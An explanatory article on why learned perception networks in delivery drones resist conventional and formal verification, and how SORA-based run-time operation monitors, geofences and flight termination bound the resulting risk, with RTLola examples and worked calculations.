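# Monitoring an operation at run time instead of verifying its learned perception component

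## Why a learned perception component is hard to verify

A learned perception component is software trained on data to turn sensor input, such as camera images, into statements about the surroundings. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. To train a network to detect people, engineers mark the people in a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the network's output mostly agrees with the marks. The engineers do not write rules for telling a person from a bush. Self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones use such components. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) names the detection of pedestrians in colour images as a task that only machine learning can do.

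Aviation authorities want evidence that software works before they let it do a job where an error could kill someone. Nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence with the usual methods for a neural network large enough to be useful. One response, developed mainly for drones, is to leave the network unverified, watch the behaviour of the whole operation with a simple trusted monitor, and end the operation when that behaviour crosses a limit. "Operation" here means everything an authority approves: the machine, its mission, the place, the conditions, the crew and the procedures.

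Suppose a drone delivers parcels to farms, flying from a depot at the edge of a town across the thinly populated land beside it. The farms have no prepared landing place, so the drone hovers over the farmyard while a neural network processes images from a camera pointing straight down. The network draws a box around each person it detects and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The flight software chooses a patch of ground without boxes, and the drone descends there. If the network misses a child lying in the grass, the drone may land on the child.

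### What verification means for conventional software

Software aboard airliners normally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, needs the most evidence, while level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety, needs none. Developers write requirements and refine them until a programmer can turn each one into code without further decisions. They also record links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. If no test reached some piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

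Suppose the delivery drone must turn back when its battery falls below 25 percent. A programmer writes one comparison, and a tester tries 26, 25 and 24 percent, then a missing or absurd reading. These few tests are enough because anyone who reads the code can see that 60 percent takes the same path as 26. DO-178C provides good reason to let a few tests stand for very many cases, though it does not prove a program free of errors. That reason depends on a complete requirement and on code that people can read.

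### Where the method breaks down

A neural network for perception has no complete specification to verify it against. Nobody can refine a requirement such as "detect every person in the landing area" into conditions on pixels, because people stand, lie, crouch under umbrellas and are half hidden behind trees. A complete specification would have to determine, for every possible image, whether it shows a person, and anyone who could write one could program the detector directly, without a neural network. Ferreira and colleagues put the lack of a well-defined specification first among the difficulties of learned perception. In practice, the training images serve as the specification, but they are a finite set of examples and don't determine the correct output for cases that fall between them.

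Traceability also fails, because no parameter in the network corresponds to umbrellas or to any other line in a requirements document. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, a poster from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues (2021) write that the demand for rigorous verification and traceability "appears inapplicable" to systems of this kind. Code coverage also loses its meaning, because a network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image. A single photograph can exercise almost all of the code without showing the tester how the network will handle the next one.

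Conventional standards also make no provision for training data. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, give this as a reason why DO-178 does not suit machine learning. Two drones can run identical code and behave differently because their developers trained the networks on different pictures. If a developer adds a few hundred images of people with umbrellas and retrains the network, any of its parameters may change, so earlier test results may not hold for the new network.

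The remaining option is large-scale testing, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 values. With 256 brightness levels for each value, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Most are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many realistic images to test. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, concludes that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space.

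Tests can still support a statistical claim. If a landing goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n good landings in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one landing in 100,000 goes wrong, a developer needs about 300,000 test landings without a failure. The calculation also assumes that test landings are drawn from the same conditions as later use, which is the bigger problem. Aviation's established risk analyses rely on failure rates, and Schopferer and colleagues call it an open question how to assess these rates for learned components.

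Accuracy measured under one set of conditions often does not hold under others. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a network for recognising traffic signs that its developers trained on German signs. It classified 96.45 percent of German test images correctly, 88.17 percent of Belgian ones and 81.50 percent of Chinese ones. The developers had removed kinds of sign that the German set lacks from the other test sets, so the network was tested only on categories it had learned. Its error rate was still more than five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones, and no one could have predicted the size of that difference from the German result. A change of season might also make the delivery drone's perception less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that is trained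 on summer images and then has to detect people in winter clothes.

The closest real case to the delivery drone comes from DLR. Torens and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and had a small neural network look for mannequins, which stood in for people, at the landing site. They made twelve flights over one airfield and labelled 587 of the recorded images by hand. The network was designed for heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. These conditions are its operational design domain, and some flights deliberately left it. The network found 51 percent of the mannequins across all flights and 87 percent on images from inside the domain. A larger network with more training data would probably do better, and these figures are for single images, so they are not failure rates for landings. But the same network's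 performance ranged from mediocre to fairly good depending on how high the drone flew and how far the camera tilted, and even inside its design domain it missed about one mannequin in eight.

### What formal verification can prove today

Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in a set at once. For image networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x if, for a given small number ε, f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. A typical tool calculates upper and lower bounds for the values in each layer, from the input through to the output. If the bounds rule out a change of answer, the network is proved robust at x. If they are too loose to do so, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or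 runs out of time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) restates the known result that this problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means the worst cases can take time exponential in the size of the network.

Tools have nevertheless become much better. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The practical limit of a few thousand neurons given in *Bounding the Black Box* is out of date. The main track included 400 tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the winner left only 209 tasks open overall, so it must have settled at least 191 of the 400.

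Verification is less advanced for object detectors, the kind of network the delivery drone needs. A detector returns a varying number of boxes with positions and scores, rather than a classifier's single label, so even the property to be verified is harder to state. The competition's main-track test for detectors uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known detector family, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network passes if at least one box still identifies the same object after a small change to the image. DLR's detector, also from the YOLO family, took images of 1280 by 960 pixels, about 450 times as many. According to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors robust, formal verification does not yet work for large detection models.

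The disturbances in these proofs are also tiny. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and a hovering drone drifts by much more than that. Accuracy falls as the disturbances grow. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained specially to make proofs succeed. The version for disturbances of 2 steps out of 255 in brightness classified 83.54 percent of the test images correctly, and a tool could prove the answer both correct and stable for 66.04 percent. For the 8-step version, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 percent.

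Faster computers and better tools will change these numbers, but they will not supply the missing requirement. A proof of local robustness starts from an image for which a person has already given the right answer, and it extends that answer to images that differ only slightly. It does not show what the network will do with an image of another farmyard. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which certifies position estimates from camera images, notes the same restriction to local robustness and the lack of a global guarantee of correctness.

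Proofs over wide ranges of input exist where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The standard example is a family of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the two aircraft, so engineers could write ten properties over ranges of those quantities, and researchers could check them. Nobody knows how to write such a property in terms of pixels, for example to describe a child in the grass.

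### Why errors are hard to notice in flight

The lack of verification matters more because a perception network's errors are hard to spot. Many conventional faults are easy to spot, such as a program crash, a frozen sensor value or a height reading that jumps to minus 4,000 metres. But a wrong output from a perception network has the same form as a right one. If the network misses the child in the farmyard, it returns an empty list of boxes, as it does for an empty farmyard.

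The network's confidence scores do not help much. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so its score cannot be used to detect failures without further work. If the network misses a person, it produces no bounding box for them, so there is no score to check.

The drone also has no independent way to check whether someone is in the yard. Its satellite receiver gives its position and its map shows buildings, but neither detects people. A laser scanner measures distance and shape. Ferreira and colleagues discuss this for emergency braking in cars, where a simple laser signal cannot separate pedestrians from other moving objects, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Similarly, a drone that refused every farmyard containing an unidentified object would leave many parcels undelivered.

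Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover for a few seconds while the network assesses the scene repeatedly, at up to 15 images per second. The network's misses are unlikely to be independent, so three images would probably not reduce a miss rate of 13 percent per image to the roughly 0.2 percent that independence would imply. A child on the ground wears the same clothes and lies in the same shadow in all three images, and whatever hid the child from the network in the first will probably still be there in the third.

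The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. If the network reports a person who is not there, the drone waits or goes elsewhere, and the delivery is only late, which the operator tends to notice. If the network misses a person who is there, the drone goes ahead with the landing, and the operator sees nothing unusual until it hits the person.

### Approving an operation as well as an aircraft

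The alternative, monitoring the operation at run time, grew out of a change in drone regulation that had little to do with neural networks. In 2015 European law still treated drones above 150 kilograms much like other aircraft and left each country to regulate lighter ones. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, called for common rules regardless of weight in its *Proposal to create common rules for operating drones in Europe* (2015). It also called for an "operation-centric" approach, in which the rules depend on how and under what conditions someone uses a drone. For example, EASA said that a drone over the open sea poses less risk than a smaller one over spectators in a stadium. EASA kept this approach in a later set of 27 proposals.

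The proposal sorted operations into three categories. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need only follow general limits, such as staying within the pilot's sight. High-risk flights in the "certified" category face requirements comparable to those for manned aviation. The "specific" category is for flights between these two, and it requires the operator to assess the risk of the operation, propose measures to reduce it, and ask the national authority for permission. The delivery drone cannot use the open category because it flies out of its pilot's sight, but its sparsely inhabited route makes it a good candidate for the specific category.

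In *Considerations of Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering in Aerospace*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2018) argued that the standards for manned aircraft apply only in part to highly autonomous drones or demand an unrealistic amount of verification, and that the results of machine learning depend strongly on the training data. They were writing at DLR when the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) was still new. SORA considers the operation together with the aircraft, which changes what can count as evidence for a developer whose network can't be verified. They used an example to show how SORA might therefore open the way for "hard-to-certify techniques", provided that designers take the operation into account from the start.

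In the 2021 poster by Schopferer and colleagues, the authority imposes constraints on the operation and a certifiable monitor checks at run time that the drone keeps to them, which can reduce the effort of verifying the learned part. DLR has continued to work on such a safe operation monitor alongside EASA's separate guidance on machine learning. The approach is appealing for the delivery drone because "Stay on the farmland side of this line and below this height" is a complete requirement. It concerns a few numbers that the drone measures without a neural network, and a tester can check it on both sides of each limit, as with the battery.

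Monitoring a limit on where the drone flies can replace verifying its network only for harms that the limit can prevent. Keeping the drone away from a town protects the people there whatever the network does. But if a child is in a farmyard inside the permitted area, the child's safety still depends on the camera and the network, or on someone making sure that the yard is empty.

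## Monitoring the operation rather than the component

A line that the drone must not cross protects the town only if something checks for a crossing throughout the flight. An operation monitor, which is a small, trusted program or electronic circuit, does this. It receives timestamped measurements, such as position, height, speed and battery charge, none of which pass through the learned perception component. Each time a new measurement arrives, the monitor evaluates its rule, which is a condition on present and past measurements. If the drone has broken the rule, the monitor triggers an action that the operator chose before take-off. The action may be a warning to a remote pilot, a turn back towards the depot, or termination, which ends the flight at once by cutting the motors or opening a parachute.

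*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the usual mathematical definition of a monitor. A trace is the finite record of everything observed so far. A monitor for a rule φ is a function that maps each trace to true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies φ, to false if every continuation violates φ, and to unknown otherwise. Later observations therefore cannot change a verdict of true or false.

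*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains that rules differ in which of these verdicts they can receive. If a rule forbids a bad state, a finite observation can show that the rule has been broken but cannot confirm that it will be kept, because the bad state may still occur. The rule about the town boundary is of this kind. While the drone is in the air, the monitor can report that it has crossed the boundary or that it has not crossed it yet. No one can confirm that the drone kept the rule until it has landed and the trace is complete.

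Testing before use covers situations that a tester picks in advance, and the results are supposed to hold for later flights. A monitor covers only the flight in progress, but it covers whatever happens on that flight, including things no tester thought of. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year adding monitors to DLR's research drones. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2017), they point out that failures in flight often come from unforeseen events that break the designers' assumptions rather than from programming errors. Software can pass every test of its requirements and still fail in this way, but a monitor can check the assumptions while the drone flies.

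An operation monitor also differs from a component monitor, which examines the inputs, internal values or outputs of the perception network. A component monitor might compare each camera image with the training images and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. The operation monitor has no access to the images, and its rules would stay the same if the operator replaced the network. Some rules still help the network indirectly. For example, a height rule can keep the drone between 20 and 50 metres, the range for which DLR designed its person detector. *Safe Operation Monitoring for Specific Category Unmanned Aircraft* (Schirmer and Torens, 2021) describes this approach, in which engineers verify a complex function for a limited set of conditions before the flight and a monitor checks during the flight that those conditions hold.

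### Five levels of monitoring

A monitor on a drone can check anything from a single sensor to the whole flight. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, 2023) sorts what can be monitored into five levels. The item, system and aircraft levels come from the development standards for civil aircraft, and the paper adds the mission and operation levels for autonomous drones.

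| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A single part | The laser scanner delivers a value every second. |
| System | Several related parts together | The acceleration measured over one second matches the change in speed. |
| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the drone gains height within three seconds. |
| Mission | Progress towards the objective of a flight | The drone carries goods from A to B and stays 200 metres away from C. |
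| Operation | Limits that every mission must respect | The drone stays inside a virtual fence. |

The mission and the operation need separate levels because a flight's objective, or the plan for reaching it, can change in mid-air. If the delivery drone diverts from one farm to another, the mission-level rules change with the destination, but the rule about the town boundary still applies.

An operation-level rule still depends on the levels below it, because a virtual fence is of little use if the drone's position reading is wrong. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) therefore combined a fence with sensor checks on a large unmanned helicopter belonging to DLR. One item-level rule warns if more than 12 readings within five seconds relied on fewer than nine satellites. A system-level rule compares the satellite receiver with the accelerometer. The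 researchers tried these rules on data from an aircraft that people had pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard, where the walls reflected the satellite signals and the measured speed was off by up to 1.5 metres per second. The checks on the satellite receiver reported 113 violations, many with the same cause, and the comparison between sensors raised another 36 alarms.

The operation level matters for approval because an operation can be safe even if the aircraft is not, as Schirmer and colleagues remark. Their example is a drone for photos and video that fails about once in a thousand hours and falls to the ground. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the airliner standard as one failure in a billion flight hours, so the drone fails about a million times as often as that standard allows. But if the operator flies it only over uninhabited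 land, a crash will almost always destroy only the drone. The danger to people depends on how often the drone falls and how likely it is that someone is underneath, and the operator can reduce the second without improving the drone by flying it over an empty place.

The same choice also means that the photo drone is acceptable only as long as it stays over empty land, and it has to stay there even when its flight software goes wrong. An operation monitor can cover this part of the safety case.

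### The safe operation monitor

In *Onboard Functional Requirements for Specific Category UAS and Safe Operation Monitoring*, Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2017) built on this idea to propose a device they called a safe operation monitor. They were working at DLR on a cargo drone meant to carry about a tonne for around 600 kilometres, flying low over thinly populated country. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot on board watches over the flight and deals with hazards, but a drone has at most a remote pilot, who follows the flight on displays in a ground station. The safe operation monitor takes over part of the onboard pilot's supervision.

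A human supervisor can respond to something no rule covers, such as smoke over the landing site. The monitor can't, but it checks every measurement against every rule throughout the flight and needs no radio link. Torens and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining the two. In a manual system, the monitor warns the pilot, who has to act. In a semi-autonomous system, the monitor warns the pilot and acts by itself if the pilot does not respond. In a fully autonomous system, the monitor acts alone and the pilot cannot overrule it. For the cargo drone, they required at least the semi-autonomous form, so that the drone would stay inside its fence even if the pilot did nothing.

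They also stress that monitoring alone does not make an operation safe. The monitor must trigger an action that puts the drone in a safe state without creating new dangers. Over sparsely populated land, terminating the flight can be the last resort, and gentler procedures can come first to avoid losing the drone. The monitor should run on separate hardware, because a fence inside the flight control computer would fail with it. Ideally, the monitor would also have its own position sensor.

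The proposal fits into SORA, whose risk model centers on the moment an operation gets out of control. In the early version that Torens and colleagues used, this happens when the operation leaves the conditions that the authority approved. The drone itself may still be working perfectly, for example if the weather has become worse than the approval allows.

A threat barrier makes it less likely that the operation gets out of control, while a harm barrier limits the harm if it does. A virtual fence, or geofence, can be either, depending on where the operator draws the line. The delivery drone could have one line at the edge of its approved area and another 50 metres further in. When the drone crosses the inner line, the monitor commands it to turn back. This is a threat barrier because the operation is still within its approval. If the drone still crosses the outer line, the operation is out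 of control. The monitor then terminates the flight as a harm barrier, and the drone comes down in an empty strip of land before it reaches the town.

A monitor can also act as a threat barrier by predicting a violation. Baumeister and colleagues used a monitor on a cargo drone from the German company Volocopter to calculate the distance to each side of the fence and estimate the time until the drone would cross it. The monitor ran in the ground station and informed the remote pilot, and they left automatic responses for later work. Torens and colleagues mention another threat barrier, a monitor that tracks satellite signal quality and starts a recovery procedure when it deteriorates.

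The distinction affects how much an operator has to prove about everything else. SORA divides medium-risk operations into six levels and requires more robust threat barriers at higher levels. A robust harm barrier can lower an operation's risk class and so move it to a lower level, where the threat barriers can be less robust. Torens and colleagues expected this to save money, because very robust threat barriers can cost almost as much as full certification. But the monitor and the termination equipment then have to be highly robust themselves.

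A monitor is most useful at levels I to IV, according to Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2020) in *Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring*, a later version of the work. At levels V and VI, SORA demands such low failure rates from the aircraft itself that they expect most of the effort to go into reliable flight control. An operator could not use a monitor to avoid this work. The paper uses SORA's newer names, "operational safety objectives" for the threat barriers and "mitigations" for the harm barriers.

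### Writing the rules down

Rules written in ordinary English often leave out details. For example, "The drone must climb when told to" doesn't specify how soon or how far it must climb. Researchers therefore prefer to write monitoring rules in formal languages, which require the author to specify such details and allow a tool to generate the monitor from the rule.

One family of such languages is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds now and at every later point. F p means that p holds now or at some later point, and F≤3 p means that it does so within three seconds. To write rules for the delivery drone, let the boundary run north to south between the town and the depot. Let x be the drone's distance east of the boundary in metres, so that x is positive over the farmland and negative on the town side. Let h be its height above the ground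 in metres. Three rules then look like this:

- The drone never crosses the boundary: G (x ≥ 0)
- The drone never flies above 100 metres: G (h ≤ 100)
- Every command to climb has an effect within three seconds: G (climb_command → F≤3 climbing)

The word "climbing" needs a definition too. Here it means that the latest height reading is at least one metre above the one before.

The three-second rule has a common form, in which a trigger must be followed by some other event before a deadline. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) calls this form bounded response. Another rule of this form requires a NASA research drone to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. Without the deadline, the monitor could never report a violation, because the drone might still reach 600 feet later.

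RTLola, a language developed by computer scientists in Saarbrücken, works directly with the numbers. According to Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, a specification has input streams for the raw measurements, output streams for values calculated from them, and triggers. A trigger describes the bad condition, whereas the formulas above describe the good one. The drone violates the specification whenever a trigger becomes true, as *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) puts it. The three rules could look like this in RTLola:

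```
input x : Float64
input height : Float64
input climb_command : Bool

trigger x < 0.0 "outside geofence"
trigger height > 100.0 "altitude too high"

output climbing :=
    height - height.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: height) >= 1.0
output watchdog
    spawn when climb_command
    close when climbing
    eval @3s with true
trigger watchdog "no climb within three seconds"
```

The expression with "offset" fetches the previous height reading. The watchdog is a timer that starts when a climb command arrives and disappears if the drone climbs. If the drone has not climbed after three seconds, the watchdog becomes true and sets off the last trigger.

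Schirmer and colleagues wrote a similar rule in six lines of RTLola and in 41 lines of conventional pseudocode. The pseudocode has to store earlier readings and run a separate timer alongside the main program, and it is easy to make mistakes in both. RTLola's tools can also calculate before the flight how much memory a specification like the one above will need. But no existing language covers every kind of rule, and most of the tools come from universities.

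A real fence usually has several sides, which makes the rule longer. For DLR's helicopter drone, Baumeister and colleagues calculated where the line through the drone's last two positions meets the line through each side of the fence. If the side lies on y = m₁x + b₁ and the drone's movement on y = m₂x + b₂, the lines meet at x = (b₂ − b₁)/(m₁ − m₂). The drone has crossed the fence if this point lies both between the two positions and between the two corners of that side. The fence had twelve sides, and the monitor needed less than 600 bytes of memory. It detected all twelve crossings in the log of an earlier flight.

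Even a simple geometric rule needs careful testing. The published code for one side of the fence calculates the slope of the drone's movement by dividing the change in longitude by the change in latitude. On an exactly east–west course the latitude does not change, so the code cannot calculate a slope, and its trigger does not fire even if the drone crosses the fence. Real position readings will rarely show exactly the same latitude, but the delivery drone would approach its boundary from the east, so its developers should test this course. Anyone who reads the code can see this problem, unlike a gap in a neural network's training.

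### One short flight, step by step

The table shows four seconds of the delivery drone's flight back to the depot. The drone flies west at 8 metres per second, and the monitor receives one set of readings per second.

| Time (s) | x (m) | Height (m) | Command | Verdict on the climb rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 60.0 | none | unknown |
| 1 | 412 | 60.0 | climb | unknown, deadline at 4 s |
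| 2 | 404 | 60.1 | none | unknown |
| 3 | 396 | 60.3 | none | unknown |
| 4 | 388 | 60.2 | none | false |

The flight software commands a climb after one second, which sets a deadline at four seconds. The next two height readings go up by 10 and 20 centimetres, less than the metre the rule requires, but the drone still has time to climb, so the verdict stays unknown. At four seconds the drone still has not climbed the required metre, so the verdict becomes false, and nothing that happens later can change it. If the last reading had been 61.5 metres, the drone would have complied with this command, but the verdict would still be unknown because the drone might fail to comply with the next one.

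The boundary and height rules remain unknown throughout, since the drone has not broken either. When the violation occurs, the drone is still 388 metres inside the boundary. The operator can therefore use the climb rule as a threat barrier and, for example, have the drone land in the nearest empty field before it meets a hill.

### Watching consequences and not causes

These rules can be exact because ordinary instruments measure everything in them. Once the position is known, only a comparison with zero is needed to decide whether the drone is over the line. It is tempting to write a similar rule for the perception network:

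G (person_in_yard → F≤1 person_reported)

The formula is well-formed temporal logic and has the same structure as the climb rule, but the monitor cannot evaluate "person_in_yard" without the network that the rule is meant to check.

Luvini and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a monitor's accuracy depends on its inputs. Their monitor checks whether pilots follow spoken instructions from air traffic controllers. In 1,495 artificial situations, where the events were given, the logic returned the expected verdict every time. On real traffic, where the complete system first had to extract events from radio speech, it reached an F1 score of 0.85 against violations marked by people (a score of 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms). The rules were just as exact in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from extracting the events.

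If the monitor checks only measurable consequences, nobody has to list the causes in advance. The boundary rule works the same way whether the drone heads for the town because of a network error, a software fault, a gust of wind or a pilot's mistake.

For the same reason, the operator learns little from a violation about what went wrong. In the short flight above, any of a weak motor, a stuck height sensor, a downdraught or a lost command could have produced the same readings. The operator knows that the drone didn't climb, but not whether it is safe to fly again the next day. Rules at the item and system levels can narrow down the cause, but the operator can't use them to check whether the network recognised what was in the image.

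Some errors also have no measurable effect until it is too late. When the drone descends towards a child the network has missed, its position, height and speed are the same as in a normal landing.

Even when a consequence is measurable, the monitor detects it only after it has begun, and the delay depends on how often the monitor receives readings. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2025), in *Active Monitoring with RTLola*, studied this on a simulated drone whose sensors shared a slow data connection. Their monitor requested the position more often as the drone approached the fence. It detected violations as early as a monitor that read every sensor twice a second, using half as much data. Far from the fence, it could go up to three seconds without a position reading. At 8 metres per second, the delivery drone covers 24 metres in that time, and after the verdict it keeps moving until the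 response takes effect.

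## Termination as the response

When the monitor reports that the delivery drone has crossed its boundary, the drone is still flying towards the town at full speed. If the monitor only sends a warning and the radio link has failed, the drone keeps flying. Terminating the flight stops it. Torens and colleagues proposed termination as a last resort and argued that a drone terminated inside its fenced area is in a permanently safe state.

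Most other responses are safe only for a time. A hovering drone can stay up only until its battery runs down, and a drone returning to the depot needs working motors, navigation and flight software until it arrives. Once a drone has come down in an empty field, it no longer endangers the town.

Termination also doesn't require identifying the fault, whereas correcting the fault would. Stopping the motors brings the drone down whatever made it cross the boundary. A controlled emergency landing would be gentler, but the drone would have to find a clear place to land, which is the job of the unverified network. With termination, the operator decides before take-off where the drone could come down, by keeping its approved area away from places where people live.

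### Cutting the motors, forcing a descent, opening a parachute

The European standards organisation CEN has drafted a standard for termination equipment, *Aerospace series* (2023). It defines termination as forcing the drone to descend and preventing further horizontal flight. The equipment can do this by shutting off all the motors, by moving the control surfaces to a preset position or cutting their power, or by stopping the motors and opening a parachute.

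A drone with several rotors and no wings falls like a thrown stone when its motors stop. If the delivery drone weighs 5 kilograms and is flying at 20 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground, it would land at about 49 metres per second with an energy of 5,900 joules, ignoring air resistance. Air resistance would reduce the energy, but not to a harmless level. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023) lists keeping the impact energy below 175 joules as one of several ways to show that a device makes an impact about 90 percent less likely to kill. A 5-kilogram drone falling from rest reaches 175 joules after 3.6 metres.

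Cutting the motors does not protect a person directly under the drone. The current European edition of SORA, version 2.5, starts from the assumption that most impacts are lethal. It is part of EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), a collection of accepted ways to comply with the drone rules.

An aircraft with wings can glide a long way after its motor stops. In an example from EASA, a small aeroplane loses power at a height of about 150 metres and travels 20 metres forward for every metre it sinks, so it lands almost 3 kilometres away. If the termination system also sets the control surfaces so that the aeroplane can't glide, EASA accepts a landing distance of 151 metres. The aeroplane then hits the ground at a steeper angle, and it may hit harder unless the chosen setting stalls it and slows its fall.

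A parachute reduces the energy most. If the delivery drone sinks at 5 metres per second in still air, it lands with about 63 joules. In a wind of 10 metres per second, it also moves sideways at roughly the speed of the wind, and its total energy rises to about 310 joules. The total stays below 175 joules only in winds of up to 6.7 metres per second. A parachute that works on a calm day may therefore not earn the same credit on a windy one, although a designer could still try to show by other tests that the impact is mild enough.

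Parachutes can also fail to open properly. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that a parachute needs a minimum height to open and that its canopy or lines can catch on a drone that is out of control and in the wrong attitude. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023), a model of drone risk in cities, assumes that the chance of avoiding a crash rises with height but never exceeds 50 percent, though the field has few measurements. In its 2023 document, EASA asks that a system for which an operator claims credit work at least 90 percent of the time once activated. Even a very reliable parachute has no time to open in the last few metres above a farmyard.

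### The volumes in SORA

SORA 2.5 divides the space around a flight into zones and assigns each one a type of procedure. The delivery drone's inner and outer lines, 50 metres apart, separate the first three zones. As before, x is the drone's distance east of the outer line.

| Zone | Delivery drone | State of the operation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | x above 50 m | In control, normal | Standard procedures |
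| Contingency volume | x from 0 to 50 m | In control, abnormal | Contingency procedures, such as turning back, holding or landing |
| Ground risk buffer | Empty strip west of the outer line | Loss of control | Emergency procedures, here termination |
| Adjacent ground area | The town and the land around it | Loss of control | Emergency services, if the drone comes down there |

The operator plans normal flights inside the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds it and provides room to correct a deviation. Together they form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is the strip of ground around the operational volume where a drone that leaves the volume has to come down.

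Contingency procedures return the drone to the flight geography or let it land safely while the operation is still in control. Emergency procedures apply once the operation is out of control, which in SORA 2.5 means that contingency procedures cannot handle the situation or that the outcome depends largely on luck. Emergency procedures are meant to regain control or to limit the danger until the flight ends. When a drone leaves the operational volume, EASA requires the operator to start termination immediately.

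Besides the zones, equipment failures can be triggers. If a motor fails in the middle of the flight geography and no contingency procedure can help, the crew may start an emergency procedure there. An abnormal situation can also begin there, for example if a backup system takes over from a failed one.

The adjacent ground area is where the drone might crash if termination also fails. Its outer edge is as far from the operational volume as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, and at least 5 kilometres away. At 20 metres per second, the drone would cover 3.6 kilometres in that time, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. Successful termination reduces this distance to a few hundred metres at most, provided the drone does not glide.

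### How far the drone travels

Where a terminated drone lands depends on its position, speed and height, the type of aircraft, how it descends and the wind, according to *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022). An operator planning a buffer has to assume unfavourable values for all of them. For the delivery drone, this means assuming it is flying straight at the town at 20 metres per second over the ground and at its maximum height of 100 metres.

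The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop. If a multirotor drone tilts backwards by an angle Θ and holds its height, it decelerates at g tan Θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from speed v is then v²/(2g tan Θ). At 20 metres per second and 45 degrees, this is about 20 metres. EASA adds the distance flown during a one-second reaction time, another 20 metres, and 7 metres for errors in the satellite position, the flight path and the map. The total is 47 metres, so the 50-metre strip is just wide enough. At 25 metres per second, the drone would need 64 metres.

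If the drone does not obey the command, it reaches the outer line and the monitor terminates the flight. Suppose that one second passes between the crossing and the moment the motors stop. The drone flies another 20 metres in that second. It then falls for √(2h/g) seconds from height h, which is about 4.5 seconds from 100 metres. Without air resistance it keeps its forward speed throughout the fall and travels another 90 metres. For a total delay t, the distance beyond the line is

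d = v × (t + √(2h/g)) = 20 × (1 + 4.5) ≈ 110 metres.

| Time (s) | x (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | The drone enters the contingency volume, and the monitor commands it to turn back. |
| 2.5 | 0 | The drone leaves the operational volume. |
| 3.5 | −20 | The motors stop. |
| 8.0 | −110 | The drone hits the ground. |

The whole sequence takes eight seconds. A delay of one second is realistic only if the monitor acts by itself and receives readings often. With one reading per second, as in the short flight described earlier, the drone could cross the line just after a reading, and the entire second would pass before the monitor detected it. *Aerospace series* gives three seconds as a typical time for recognising a failure and for the pilot to react. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), which covers termination systems for lower-risk operations, also uses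 three seconds as a cautious value. With a delay of three seconds, the drone would land 150 metres past the line.

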